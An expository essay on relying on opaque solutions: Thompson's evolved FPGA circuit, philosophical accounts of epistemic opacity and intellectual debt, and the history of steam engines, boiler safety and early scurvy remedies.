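# Relying on machine solutions that people cannot explain

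## Using a solution without knowing why it works

An opaque solution is one that people know works but nobody can explain. People used such solutions long before computers existed. Engineers ran steam engines before physicists had a theory of heat, and doctors prescribed medicines that worked in ways nobody could describe. Computers have since added many more. Programs now play Go, forecast the weather, write software and prove theorems in ways that their makers often cannot explain. Historians of technology study opaque solutions, and so do philosophers of science, who ask when people may rely on them and what they lose by doing so.

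Verifying a solution means establishing that it works or is correct, by test, measurement or formal check. Explaining it means giving an account of why it works that lets a person predict what happens when conditions change. A small electronic circuit from the 1990s was verified extensively, but for some time there was almost no explanation of why it worked.

### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell two tones apart. The input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps between two levels, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second). The output had to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson (1997) explained in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that the task would be trivial for a circuit with a clock or external timing components. He allowed neither and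 limited the circuit to 100 logic cells, and many people told him it could not be done. Each cell passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds, while the tones had periods about 100,000 times longer.

The cells sat in a 10 × 10 corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose wiring and cell functions a user sets by loading a string of bits. For this corner the string was 1,800 bits long. Thompson left the choice of bits to a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The computer first wrote fifty random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip and fed in ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in an order that it reshuffled every time. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. With *i* for the integrator's reading after a burst, the score was proportional to

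| k₁ × (sum of *i* over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of *i* over the 10 kHz bursts) |

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed greatly between the two tones, whichever tone got the high voltage. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. When he set both constants to 1, the search got stuck on such circuits.

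To make the next generation, the computer kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones from parents drawn at random, with a bias towards high scorers. With a probability of 0.7, it joined the front of one parent's string to the rest of another's. It also flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. It repeated the testing and breeding for 5,000 generations. At five seconds each, the roughly 250,000 tests took two to three weeks. There are 2^1800 possible strings, a number with 542 digits.

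The best of the random circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 650, the best circuit responded differently to the two tones. At generation 2,550, the best circuit's waveforms were, in Thompson's words, "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. From then on, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts, with no delay that Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

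Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. He traced every path of wires that could lead to the output, and about half of the cells were on one. Next he had a program clamp cells one at a time, which meant fixing a cell's output at a constant 0 or 1. The program kept each clamp that did no harm. He counted 32 working cells. But some of the cells that he could not clamp without harm had no connected path to the output. Clamping the function of one of them severely degraded the circuit, although that function's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, which a logic diagram does not show.

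The design also depended on the chip's temperature and on the particular piece of silicon it used. During the search the chip's case had stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop out for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to flicker upwards. He also loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, where the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations of search restored perfect performance. The original design also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

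A solution's tested range is the set of conditions under which someone has shown it to work. Thompson's circuit had a narrow tested range, and no one could see its limits from the design. Two regions of a chip that are identical on paper differ slightly in their delays and capacitances, and the search had tuned the circuit to one of them.

### Verification without explanation

Thompson knew that his circuit worked because he had measured it, and the measurements would have been just as good if he had never looked inside. But he had little basis for predicting what a change would do. He did know that the circuit had no clock, so it could keep time only by the natural behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature. He was therefore not surprised that the circuit drifted as it got hotter or colder.

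He and a colleague later studied the circuit with probes, power measurements, simulations and a copy built from separate chips. They found that the output settles within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping from high to low, and that it settles correctly according to how long the input had been high. Yet they could detect no activity in the circuit while the input was high. Neither the simulations nor the copy reproduced the effect. They guessed that some stray capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges, but could not confirm it. They did work out what the disconnected cells do. These cells lie on or next to the paths of certain signals and fine-tune delays that have to be just right.

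The most useful result of this work was a partial explanation. The circuit's logic returns to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, so a fault is very unlikely to build up slowly and make the circuit fail after weeks of working well. Half-second tests could not have shown this. The analysis would have been valuable to an engineer who wanted to use the circuit in a product, even though the core of the timing mechanism remained unexplained.

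Arithmetic shows more clearly how checking an answer can be easier than finding it. To find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,633, someone who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) needs 24 divisions to reach 89, the first that divides it evenly. Someone given the answer, 89 × 97, needs only one multiplication to check it. For a 20-digit number with two 10-digit prime factors, the search may take as many as 455 million divisions, while the check is still a single multiplication, which is long but can be done with pencil and paper. The person checking doesn't need to know how the other person found the factors, or to trust them.

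The example makes opaque solutions look easier to verify than many of them are. The product of 89 and 97 is 8,633 under all conditions, so one check is enough. The same is true of a formal proof, which is written out so completely that a computer can check every step. But measuring a circuit or testing a drug only shows how it performs under conditions like those of the test. Much of the disagreement about opaque solutions comes from treating a passed test as though it meant the same in both cases.

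### Epistemic opacity

The standard term for Thompson's situation is epistemic opacity, which comes from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who studied computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines it relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". For a computation, these are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

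These definitions cover both processes that people lack the time to follow and processes that nobody could ever follow. Suppose that a simulation takes a trillion arithmetic steps. A person who checked one step a second without a break would need about 32,000 years. Yet each step is elementary, and a million people who shared the work could finish in twelve days. Only the time available stops a person from following the computation. A March 2026 post on Crooked Timber, a blog whose contributors include philosophers, interprets Humphreys as describing this practical kind of ignorance, in which one can weigh the effort of watching the steps against the value of the output. The claim that nobody could ever follow a process, however much time and help they had, is much stronger. It implies a limit on human understanding, and whether such a limit exists is disputed. Humphreys's phrase about a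 person's nature could fit either situation, since a short life is as much a part of human nature as a small memory. He himself emphasized practice, because he thought that philosophers of science had too often asked what someone could work out in principle and ignored what people can actually do. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity is a matter of degree.

The definition leaves unclear which elements are relevant, a weakness Beisbart (2021) identified in *Opacity thought through*. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at a given date, a scientist can inspect all of them because there are few, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are tiny, such as single additions, nobody can know them all, but then it is doubtful that each one matters. Other philosophers have tried to repair the definition by calling a computation opaque when nobody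 can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart found this too narrow as well, and proposed that a method is opaque to the degree that it is hard for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

Thompson's circuit is a good argument for Beisbart's version. It has 32 working cells and can be drawn on one page, so the number of steps was not the obstacle. Thompson could list all the parts but could not explain why the circuit worked, because he had not identified one physical effect. The circuit is opaque under Humphreys's definition, since that effect is surely relevant, but the definition gives no reason to think the opacity is essential, because someone with better instruments might find the effect.

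Users may also be unable to understand a program because a company keeps it secret or because they lack the training to read it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, distinguish these cases from opacity that comes from complexity and affects every user equally. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, and teaching solves the lack of training. In both cases somebody can already explain the solution, so it is not opaque in the sense used here.

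### The argument for relying on opaque solutions

The case for using such solutions is easiest to examine when its steps stand apart:

1. People have limited time and memory.
2. Some problems may have no solution that is short enough for a person to follow.
3. Machine search can find solutions of that kind.
4. People can test whether a solution succeeds without following it.
5. Therefore people can benefit from solutions that they do not understand.

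People clearly have limited time and memory, although writing, teamwork and computers all stretch those limits. Premise 2 is less certain, which is why it includes the word "may". Mathematicians know only very long proofs of some theorems, but shorter proofs may exist that nobody has found.

Thompson's later work is a reason not to generalise from one nearly impenetrable solution, because it produced a fairly intelligible one to the same problem. *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* (Silva and Floriano, 2009) describes an experiment in which Thompson and Paul Layzell set the two-tone task again. They ran every candidate on four different chips, held at different temperatures, and scored it only by its worst result. The search produced a circuit that worked in all those conditions. Its central mechanism could also be explained. The circuit oscillates differently for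 each tone, and an ordinary digital simulator reproduced its behaviour. The circuit tested across a wider range of conditions also had the clearer mechanism, but the comparison is not clean, because the second experiment gave the circuit a clock signal and the first did not.

Premise 3 has better support. Thompson explained in 1997 that a human designer has to break a system into parts and restrict how they interact, because otherwise the equations become unmanageable. A search that scores only the finished behaviour needs no such restrictions. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) hypothesises that conventional methods stay inside constrained regions of the space of possible circuits and never consider most of it, while evolutionary search can reach some of the rest. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a replication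 that evolved a working tone discriminator on current hardware, so the original result was not limited to one laboratory or chip. These experiments establish that search finds solutions people would not have designed, but not that people could never follow them, which is what the premise strictly needs.

The sharpest dispute is over premise 4. Critics ask how anyone can be sure a model is right without knowing why it makes its predictions. Defenders of computational reliabilism answer that a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time justifies belief in its results, even if nobody knows how it works. People trusted microscopes, for example, without knowing much optics. Doboszewski and Elder side with the defenders, but they would let astronomers use opaque machine-learning methods to make images of black holes only where other methods provide independent checks on the results.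 Thompson's circuit easily met that condition because anyone with an oscilloscope could check its output. Premise 4 is hard to defend when an opaque method is the only source of the answer.

The conclusion does not need premise 2. People can benefit from a solution that nobody has explained yet, as users of many drugs do, whether or not a short explanation exists. Premise 2 is relevant to how long people will go without knowing why the solution works. The conclusion is also modest, because it covers whether people can benefit but not what harm may follow later.

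### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology at Harvard, has given the best-known account of this problem. He says people take on "intellectual debt" when they find out what works and leave the reasons for later. The name comes from technical debt, the programmers' term for the maintenance problems that hasty changes to a system create. He first made the argument in a *New Yorker* article, which the Berkman Klein Center's *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019) introduces, and developed it in *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022). Drug researchers have long worked this way. They try substances until one helps, and the reason may be discovered decades later, as it was with aspirin, or never. Zittrain does not condemn this, and writes that only a "consummate pedant" would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he worries that machine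 learning extends this way of working to almost every field at once, and he gives three reasons for his concern.

Without an explanation, it is hard to predict how a solution will cope with unusual situations. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph in a way that no viewer would notice, and Google's image classifier then labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. The classifier's reliability on ordinary photographs had given no hint of this failure. Thompson's light bulb is a smaller example of the same problem. His circuit degraded gradually and in a direction that he could make sense of, whereas the classifier failed all at once, on an input that someone had built to defeat it.

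Zittrain also worries about systems that interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest copy of a textbook on flies cost more than 1.7 million dollars on Amazon. He worked out that one seller always set its price at 99.83 per cent of a rival's, while the rival charged 127.059 per cent of the first seller's price. Each full round therefore raised the prices by about 27 per cent, enough to take a 50-dollar book past 1.7 million dollars after 44 rounds. The story shows that rules that are sensible separately can produce absurd results together. It is not evidence about opaque solutions as such, because both rules could be explained in a sentence, but opacity makes such results harder to foresee. If nobody knows how twenty drugs work, people can find out which of them clash only by testing, and twenty drugs form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations.

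The worry that Zittrain calls the most profound is about research itself. Companies hold much of the data that machine learning needs, and they may be content with answers that have no theory behind them. If public funding also rewards answers, academics have less reason to work out the explanations later. Unexplained answers then accumulate where the people most interested in explaining them cannot see them. Zittrain offers thin evidence for this prediction, mainly the unease of a protein-folding researcher whose field a machine-learning model had overtaken. He proposes that people publicly record where they rely on unexplained answers, and deposit the data and algorithms behind widely used systems where scholars can study them. Researchers could then start with the cases that look most dangerous.

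### Regularities without a simple theory

Calling a missing explanation a debt implies that someone could, at least in principle, supply it. David Weinberger, a former philosophy professor who writes about technology, doubts that this is always possible. In Aeon's *Our world is a black box*, he contrasts two views of machine-learning models that nobody understands. On the first, the lack of an explanation is a drawback that people accept because the output is useful. On the second, it reflects a truth about the world, because the models work by tracking a great many small, interdependent particulars that do not reduce to a rule a person could state.

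*A Plea for Inexplicability* (Weinberger, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that links a pattern of veins in the retina to the onset of arthritis, but only when fifty other factors in the health record have certain values. Even if each factor were simply high or low, there would be about 10^15 combinations. Such a regularity could be real and useful for prediction, and there might be no shorter way to express it than to run the model. Weinberger also points out that people commonly express alarm at not knowing how such systems work, but overlook how remarkable it is that they work.

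Successful prediction without a theory does not show that no theory exists. Astronomers predicted the positions of planets with elaborate tables for many centuries before Newton found a short law that explained those positions. Weinberger concedes that some things are inexplicable only because nobody has found the explanation, but he claims that this is not true of everything. His claim is plausible for human metabolism or next week's book sales, but very hard to prove in any given case, because people can fail to find a theory for a long time even if one exists.

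Zittrain accepts that nature may contain relationships that people can predict but never reduce to a formula, and he adds that people are about to build many more such things themselves. If so, some intellectual debt will be permanent, and people who rely on those solutions will only be able to verify that they work, not explain why.

General argument does not settle how often that happens, or how badly it turns out. Particular cases offer better evidence, and three questions bring it out:

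1. How did people know that the solution worked?
2. What happened outside the tested range?
3. Did an explanation come later, and did it change anything?

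## Steam engines before thermodynamics

Mine owners could judge a steam engine without a theory of heat by measuring the water it lifted and counting the bushels of coal it burned. Engineers used those two quantities to improve the engine for more than a century, and for most of that time physicists had no correct theory of heat.

### Newcomen's engine and Smeaton's experiments

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, built the first successful steam engine in 1712. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes how it worked. A heavy pump rod hung from one end of a rocking beam and pulled up a piston at the other, while steam at atmospheric pressure filled the cylinder below the piston. A valve then shut off the boiler, and a jet of cold water condensed the steam. This left a partial vacuum, so the atmosphere pushed the piston down and the beam lifted the pump rod.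 The engine repeated this ten to twelve times a minute.

People could always explain part of how Newcomen's engine worked. Scientists had studied atmospheric pressure in the seventeenth century, and anyone who knew their work could say why the piston fell and estimate its force. The air presses on each square inch with a force of about 15 pounds, and Newcomen subtracted between a quarter and a third of that for friction and the imperfect vacuum. A cylinder 40 inches across, with an area of about 1,257 square inches, therefore pulled with a force of 12,600 to 14,100 pounds. But nobody could say how much coal the engine ought to need.

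Builders worked from rules of thumb. In 1721 Henry Beighton published a table in the *Ladies' Diary* that listed the cylinder and pump sizes needed to raise a given amount of water from a given depth. Builders enlarged their cylinders in small steps, because a bigger cylinder also needed a different boiler, valves and pipes. Marten Triewald, who had built several engines in north-east England, took a larger step in 1728 when he put up an engine with an almost unprecedented 36-inch cylinder at the Dannemora mines in Sweden. It ran, but it kept breaking down because its parts were badly proportioned, and the mine abandoned it in 1734. Triewald had gone beyond the tested range, and he could not tell from his experience where that range ended.

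John Smeaton, the leading civil engineer of the next generation, replaced rules of thumb with experiments. The usual measure of an engine's fuel economy came to be its "duty", the number of pounds of water it raised one foot by burning one bushel of coal. Pole (1844), in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, reports that Smeaton surveyed fifteen engines around Newcastle in 1769 and found an average duty of 5.59 million. Smeaton then built an experimental engine at his home near Leeds. According to Masterton (2024), in *Smeaton vs Watt*, he ran 130 tests on it and isolated the effects of factors such as the load on the piston, the valve timing, the injection nozzle and the type of coal by varying one at a time. He used the results to draw up a table of the best proportions for engines of different powers.

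Smeaton's engine of 1772 for the Long Benton colliery achieved a duty of 9.45 million, 69 per cent above the average in his survey. Other accounts give different gains because they compare it with different engines. Grace's Guide's *Long Benton Colliery* gives a duty of 9.1 million, almost double the 4.6 million of the engine it replaced. Masterton says it was 25 per cent more efficient than any earlier engine. Pole put the improvement at nearly 50 per cent and noted that Smeaton does not seem to have added anything new to the machine.

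Smeaton could use his method to find good sizes and settings for an engine's existing parts, but not to invent new ones. His engines still heated and cooled the same cylinder at every stroke, which wasted most of the coal.

### Watt's separate condenser

James Watt, who made scientific instruments at the University of Glasgow, met this problem while repairing a small model of a Newcomen engine. He too began with small changes, trying a wooden cylinder and adjusting the jet to spray just enough water to condense the steam. He found that keeping the cylinder hot saved fuel but reduced the engine's power. Water boils at a lower temperature in a vacuum, so some of the injected water boiled in the hot cylinder, and the new steam spoiled the vacuum. The chemist William Cullen had already published this effect of a vacuum on boiling, and Watt knew of it.

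Better proportions could not remove the conflict. In 1765 Watt thought of the separate condenser, a second vessel that stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot. He patented it in 1769, and his first full-scale engines started work in 1776. Their duty was about 18 million at first and later reached 26 million. These were good results rather than typical ones. Pole gives an average of 19.6 million for seventeen Watt engines at work in Cornwall in 1793.

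Watt had no correct theory of heat, but he knew why existing engines wasted coal, so he could work out what a better engine would need. His partial explanation led to a bigger improvement than Smeaton's 130 tests. At Chacewater, a deep Cornish mine, Smeaton's largest engine had trouble keeping the water down. In 1778 a single engine from Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton took over the work, with one of Smeaton's cylinders as its outer jacket.

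### High-pressure steam in Cornwall

Watt opposed high-pressure steam, partly because he feared that explosions would turn the public against steam power. Around 1800, when Watt's patent expired, the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick introduced a compact engine that used steam at about 25 pounds per square inch and released it into the air. It was cheap to install but burned about a quarter more coal than Watt's engines. In 1812 Trevithick combined high pressure with a condenser. In this "Cornish engine", a valve cut off the steam early in the stroke, sometimes only a tenth of the way through, and the steam already in the cylinder expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way.

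Cornish mines had to ship their coal from Wales, so their owners cared a great deal about duty, the foot-pounds of work an engine did per bushel of coal. From 1811 they sponsored *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly that listed the duty and technical details of engines across the county. Nuvolari argues in *Data for engineering design* that sharing this information sped up progress, because engineers could see which designs performed best and build on them. Between 1821 and 1844 the average duty rose from 28 million to more than 50 million, and that of the best engines rose from 47 million to more than 100 million. Pole, who recorded these gains, found the changes so gradual that he could hardly say who had made each one.

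Nuvolari equates each million of duty with about 0.15 per cent of thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's heat that becomes useful work.

| Engines | Duty (millions) | Approximate thermal efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines near Newcastle, 1769 (average) | 5.59 | 0.8% |
| Smeaton's Long Benton engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 1.4% |
| Watt's first pumping engines | 18 | 2.7% |
| Watt's established design | 26 | 3.9% |
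| Cornish engines, early 1840s (average) | over 50 | 7.5% |
| Cornish engines, early 1840s (best) | over 100 | 15% |

The rule assumes average coal. Cornish engines burned better coal, and a Cornish bushel weighed 94 pounds, compared with 84 in Newcastle, so the last two percentages are too high. Correcting for the weight alone would reduce 15 per cent to about 13.

Nobody at the time could explain the Cornish results. Engineers thought the pressure of steam drove an engine much as falling water drives a wheel. A little water falling a long way does the same work as a lot of water falling a short way. By analogy, they expected a little high-pressure steam to do the same work as a lot of low-pressure steam, so they had no reason to think high pressure would save fuel.

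Some engineers outside Cornwall refused to believe the figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He objected that the Cornish reports went beyond "the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". Yet *Lean's Engine Reporter* had listed engines above 60 million since 1827. Palmer rejected accurate measurements because his theory was wrong. Disbelief was only one reason that other districts kept their low-pressure engines. Coal was cheaper in Lancashire, and cotton mills needed a smoother motion than the Cornish engine produced.

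### Carnot's limit

Physicists of the early nineteenth century generally thought heat was an invisible fluid, caloric, that nothing could create or destroy. Experiments on engines appeared to confirm this. George Lee, a cotton manufacturer in Salford, compared the heat that left the boiler of a Watt engine with the heat that reached its condenser and found them very close. In fact the engine was turning about 2.5 per cent of the heat into work, but his measurements were too rough to show it.

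Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, published the first general analysis in 1824. He accepted caloric and compared its passage from the boiler to the condenser to a fall of water, but he measured the height of the fall by temperature, not pressure. He then imagined a perfect engine that ran through four steps:

1. A hot body heats the cylinder. The water turns to steam at a constant temperature and pushes the piston out.
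2. The hot body moves away. The steam keeps expanding, and cools to the temperature of the condenser.
3. A cold body touches the cylinder. The piston moves back in, and the steam gives up heat at a constant low temperature.
4. The cold body moves away. Further compression warms the contents to their starting temperature.

This engine can also run backwards, using work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one. This means that no engine working between the same two temperatures can be more efficient. Suppose the perfect engine takes 100 units of heat from the boiler, turns 35 into work and passes 65 to the condenser. Suppose also that a rival engine could turn 40 of its 100 units into work and pass on 60. The rival could use 35 units of its work to drive the perfect engine backwards, which would take 65 units from the condenser and return 100 to the boiler. The boiler would end up unchanged,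 and the condenser would have lost 5 units of heat, all converted to work. A ship with such a pair of engines could cross the ocean using only heat from the sea, but nobody has ever found a way to do this.

The example uses the modern version of the argument. Carnot believed that all 100 units of heat reached the condenser, so for him the rival's extra work would have come from nothing. In the 1840s James Joule showed that work turns into heat by stirring water with a paddle driven by a falling weight and measuring how much the water warmed. Rudolf Clausius reconciled the two results in 1850 by recognizing that an engine converts some of its heat into work and passes on the rest, so energy is conserved rather than heat. Carnot's conclusion that the two temperatures set the limit still held.

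William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supplied a temperature scale that starts at absolute zero, and on this scale the limit takes a simple form. If the steam enters at temperature Th and the condenser is at Tc, the highest possible efficiency is

1 − Tc/Th

With a condenser at 293 K (20 °C), the limit on efficiency for steam at 373 K (100 °C, the boiling point at atmospheric pressure) is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent. For steam at 453 K (180 °C), which has a pressure of about ten atmospheres, the limit is 1 − 293/453, or about 35 per cent.

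Engineers could now see how much room for improvement was left. Watt's established design had reached about 4 per cent efficiency, while the limit for steam at atmospheric pressure was 21 per cent. Unlike Palmer's ceiling, this limit was correct. The formula also explained the Cornish savings. Steam at high pressure is hotter, so more of its heat can become work, provided the engine lets it expand and cool before it reaches the condenser.

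Theory was most useful for engines that nobody had built yet. In 1825 the mine manager John Taylor ordered two new engines for the Wheal Alfred mine to settle an argument. One expanded its steam in a single cylinder. The other, a "compound" engine designed by Arthur Woolf, expanded it in two cylinders, one after the other. Both reached about 42 million, and because the compound engine cost more, Cornish engineers abandoned it. That was the right choice at the pressures they used, which were commonly around 40 psi and never went above 60 in the Leans' reports. But the compound engine's advantage appears only above 60 or 70 psi, so nobody could have predicted its later success from the 1825 trial. In a single cylinder, the walls cool as the steam expands, and they then condense part of the next charge of hot steam. With two cylinders, the temperature of each varies less. In the early 1850s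 John Elder, a close associate of the engineering professor William Rankine, built compound engines for ships, where they soon became standard.

Even so, Nuvolari concludes that thermodynamics had a limited effect on everyday design. The exchange of heat between the steam and the cylinder walls was too complicated to calculate, and a 1910 engineering textbook still told designers to settle such questions by experiment. Carnot's paper had no effect on engine builders for decades.

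### Boiler explosions

As pressures rose, boilers became more dangerous. The Cornish boiler had one large flue, a tube that carried the fire through the water. It was reliable at 40 psi, but at about 50 psi the flue tended to collapse. In 1844 the Manchester engineer William Fairbairn and a partner patented a version with two smaller flues that could withstand up to 300 psi. In the 1840s some users put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure. Grace's Guide's *Boiler Explosions* lists the main causes of explosions as too much pressure, too little water, and poor design or construction. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes an account of a boiler that burst at a bobbin factory next to a school and killed eight children.

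Americans worried most about steamboats. In 1824 the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines on boats, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, members had almost no information about boilers, and the resolution died. The US Treasury later had the Franklin Institute, a society of engineers and craftsmen in Philadelphia, investigate explosions by experiment. The institute published its first report in 1836. Congress passed safety laws in 1838 and 1852. The 1852 law required inspectors to examine passenger steamers at least once a year and test their boilers hydrostatically, by filling them with water and raising the pressure. A weak boiler leaks or splits in this test without exploding, because water hardly expands when the pressure drops.

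A correspondent of Scientific American credited the 1852 law with making explosions rare. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and steamboat traffic, confirms that this law, unlike the 1838 law, brought a dramatic initial drop in explosions. But it finds that boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, and suggests that the government's research may have done more good than its rules.

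In Britain, rival theories of boiler explosions often puzzled inquest juries, and Electric Scotland describes how coroners called in independent engineers such as Fairbairn. An 1872 article listed in *Boiler Explosions* still argued against the idea that electricity caused them. Fairbairn also proposed an inspection service, which the Manchester Steam Users' Association began in 1854 for owners who chose to subscribe. Few did, and between 1864 and 1874 boiler explosions killed 617 people. Parliament then passed the *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* to improve inquiries. Section 5 gave owners and users 24 hours to report an explosion to the Board of Trade and say which part had failed. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code, a set of construction rules, in 1915.

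Very little of this remedy came from the theory of heat. Inspectors could test a boiler without having heard of Carnot or Clausius, but they did need a theory of the strength of metal. In a cylindrical shell, the stress in the wall is the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. For a boiler 6 feet across with half-inch plates, steam at 40 psi puts a stress of 2,880 psi on the metal. An engineer who had measured how much stress the plates could bear could then calculate the margin of safety. Careful practice also mattered a great deal. Engineers in Cornwall used the highest pressures in Britain, yet Nuvolari's figures show no boiler explosions there between 1831 and 1850.

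### What engineers know, and when techniques stop improving

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, argued in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) that engineering knowledge is not just applied science. As Nuvolari summarises one of his arguments, engineers collect and analyse data systematically to compensate for the lack of an adequate theory. In Vincenti's best-known example, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers of different shapes in a wind tunnel at Stanford University between 1916 and 1926, giving aircraft designers data that no theory could then provide. Smeaton had worked in much the same way. On this view, people can know a great deal about a machine they cannot explain, including how its performance changes with each dimension, but only within the range they have measured.

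In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr claims that a technique tends to stop improving when people know little about why it works, because they do not know which changes are worth trying or how to adapt it to new conditions. He calls the knowledge of why a technique works its "epistemic base".

The Cornish engine partly supports Mokyr's claim. Its duty rose quickly until about 1846 and then levelled off, while marine compound engines, which drew on thermodynamics, kept improving. But Cornish mining also declined after 1850, so engineers built fewer engines and had fewer chances to experiment. The earlier history fits his claim less well, because average duty rose about ninefold between 1769 and the early 1840s, before there was a correct theory of heat. A narrow base of knowledge may eventually stop progress, but here it took a long time. The base was also wider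 than it looks, because Newcomen knew about atmospheric pressure and Watt knew why cylinders wasted steam.

### The wheel experiment

We cannot know from history what Cornish engineers would have achieved if they had understood even less, but in 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published a laboratory experiment on the same question. They gave French students a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each spoke. The students had to make the wheel roll faster down a sloping track about a metre long. Each weight had 12 possible positions, so there were 20,736 arrangements. The distance of the weights from the axle and the starting position of the wheel's centre of mass determined its speed.

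The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and all but the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Each student then looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Someone guessing at random would get about 3.3 right.

The wheels' average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, closing roughly 70 per cent of the gap to the fastest possible speed of about 154. But the students' understanding did not improve. The average score on the prediction test was 4.60 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

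In another 14 chains, each student could also write a short theory for the next student. The wheels improved at about the same rate, and understanding barely changed, although the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant, and only six of the 56 students who received one got a theory that covered both factors. Students who received a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels. Palmer made a similar mistake in 1838, when a poor theory led him to dismiss designs that worked.

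Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, praised the experiment but questioned its conclusion. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, he said that an imperfect understanding is not the same as none. The students did not move the weights at random and avoided changes that would obviously slow the wheel. Derex and his colleagues agree that the students had useful intuitions, which probably sped up the improvement. François Osiurak and colleagues challenged the conclusion more directly in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). They repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheels got faster.

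The two results leave it unclear whether understanding usually grows along such chains. The original experiment still shows that a design can improve a lot while its makers remain poor at predicting its behaviour. It does not show that they could improve it without any intuitions, or that the same would happen with a machine that has hundreds of parts and takes months to test.

### How far the comparison with machine solutions holds

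Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software safety, compared steam engines with software in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. Some researchers claim that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is repeating the steam engine's history. The comparison holds best for how people found improvements. Cornish engineers kept the designs with the highest duty, and the genetic algorithm that produced Thompson's circuit kept the circuits with the highest scores. Neither method required an explanation of why a design worked, and neither showed how it would behave in untested conditions.

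But by Watt's time, a steam engine's boiler made the steam, its cylinder used it and its condenser cooled it, so an engineer with a faulty engine could check whether each part was doing its job. Thompson's circuit had no parts with separate jobs like these, and some of its cells helped it work without being connected to the output.

Steam engines also changed slowly enough for theorists to catch up. Smeaton's tests took about two years, whereas Thompson's whole search took a few weeks. Carnot published 112 years after Newcomen built his engine, and his analysis still applied to the engines then in use. If designs change every few months, people may not be able to explain a design until after they have stopped using it.

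A boiler explosion could kill dozens of people, but it did not make other boilers explode, and engineers could examine the wreck while the rest kept working. Each boiler had its own plates, rivets and wear. Copies of a program, however, are identical, so they share every fault, and the same input can make them all fail at once.

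## Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

A mine owner could judge a steam engine from its coal bill. Doctors have a harder time judging a medicine, because many patients recover without treatment and others die in spite of it. The Royal Navy found a remedy for scurvy, used it with great success and later replaced it with a much weaker one. Hardly anyone noticed, because nobody knew which ingredient made the remedy effective.

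### Lind's trial

People get scurvy when their food contains too little vitamin C. Their gums swell and rot, their legs weaken, they bleed under the skin, and without treatment they die. Fresh fruit, vegetables and meat supply the vitamin, but the biscuit and salt meat on eighteenth-century ships did not. The historian Ulrich Tröhler writes in the James Lind Library that scurvy killed at least 380 of about 510 men on one ship of Lord Anson's voyage round the world in the 1740s.

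Some sailors already knew that citrus fruit helped against scurvy. Milne (2012), in *Who was James Lind, and what exactly did he achieve?*, mentions that in 1498 Vasco da Gama sent ashore for oranges for his sick crew, and that in 1617 John Woodall of the East India Company recommended lemon juice for every ship. But doctors recommended many other remedies.

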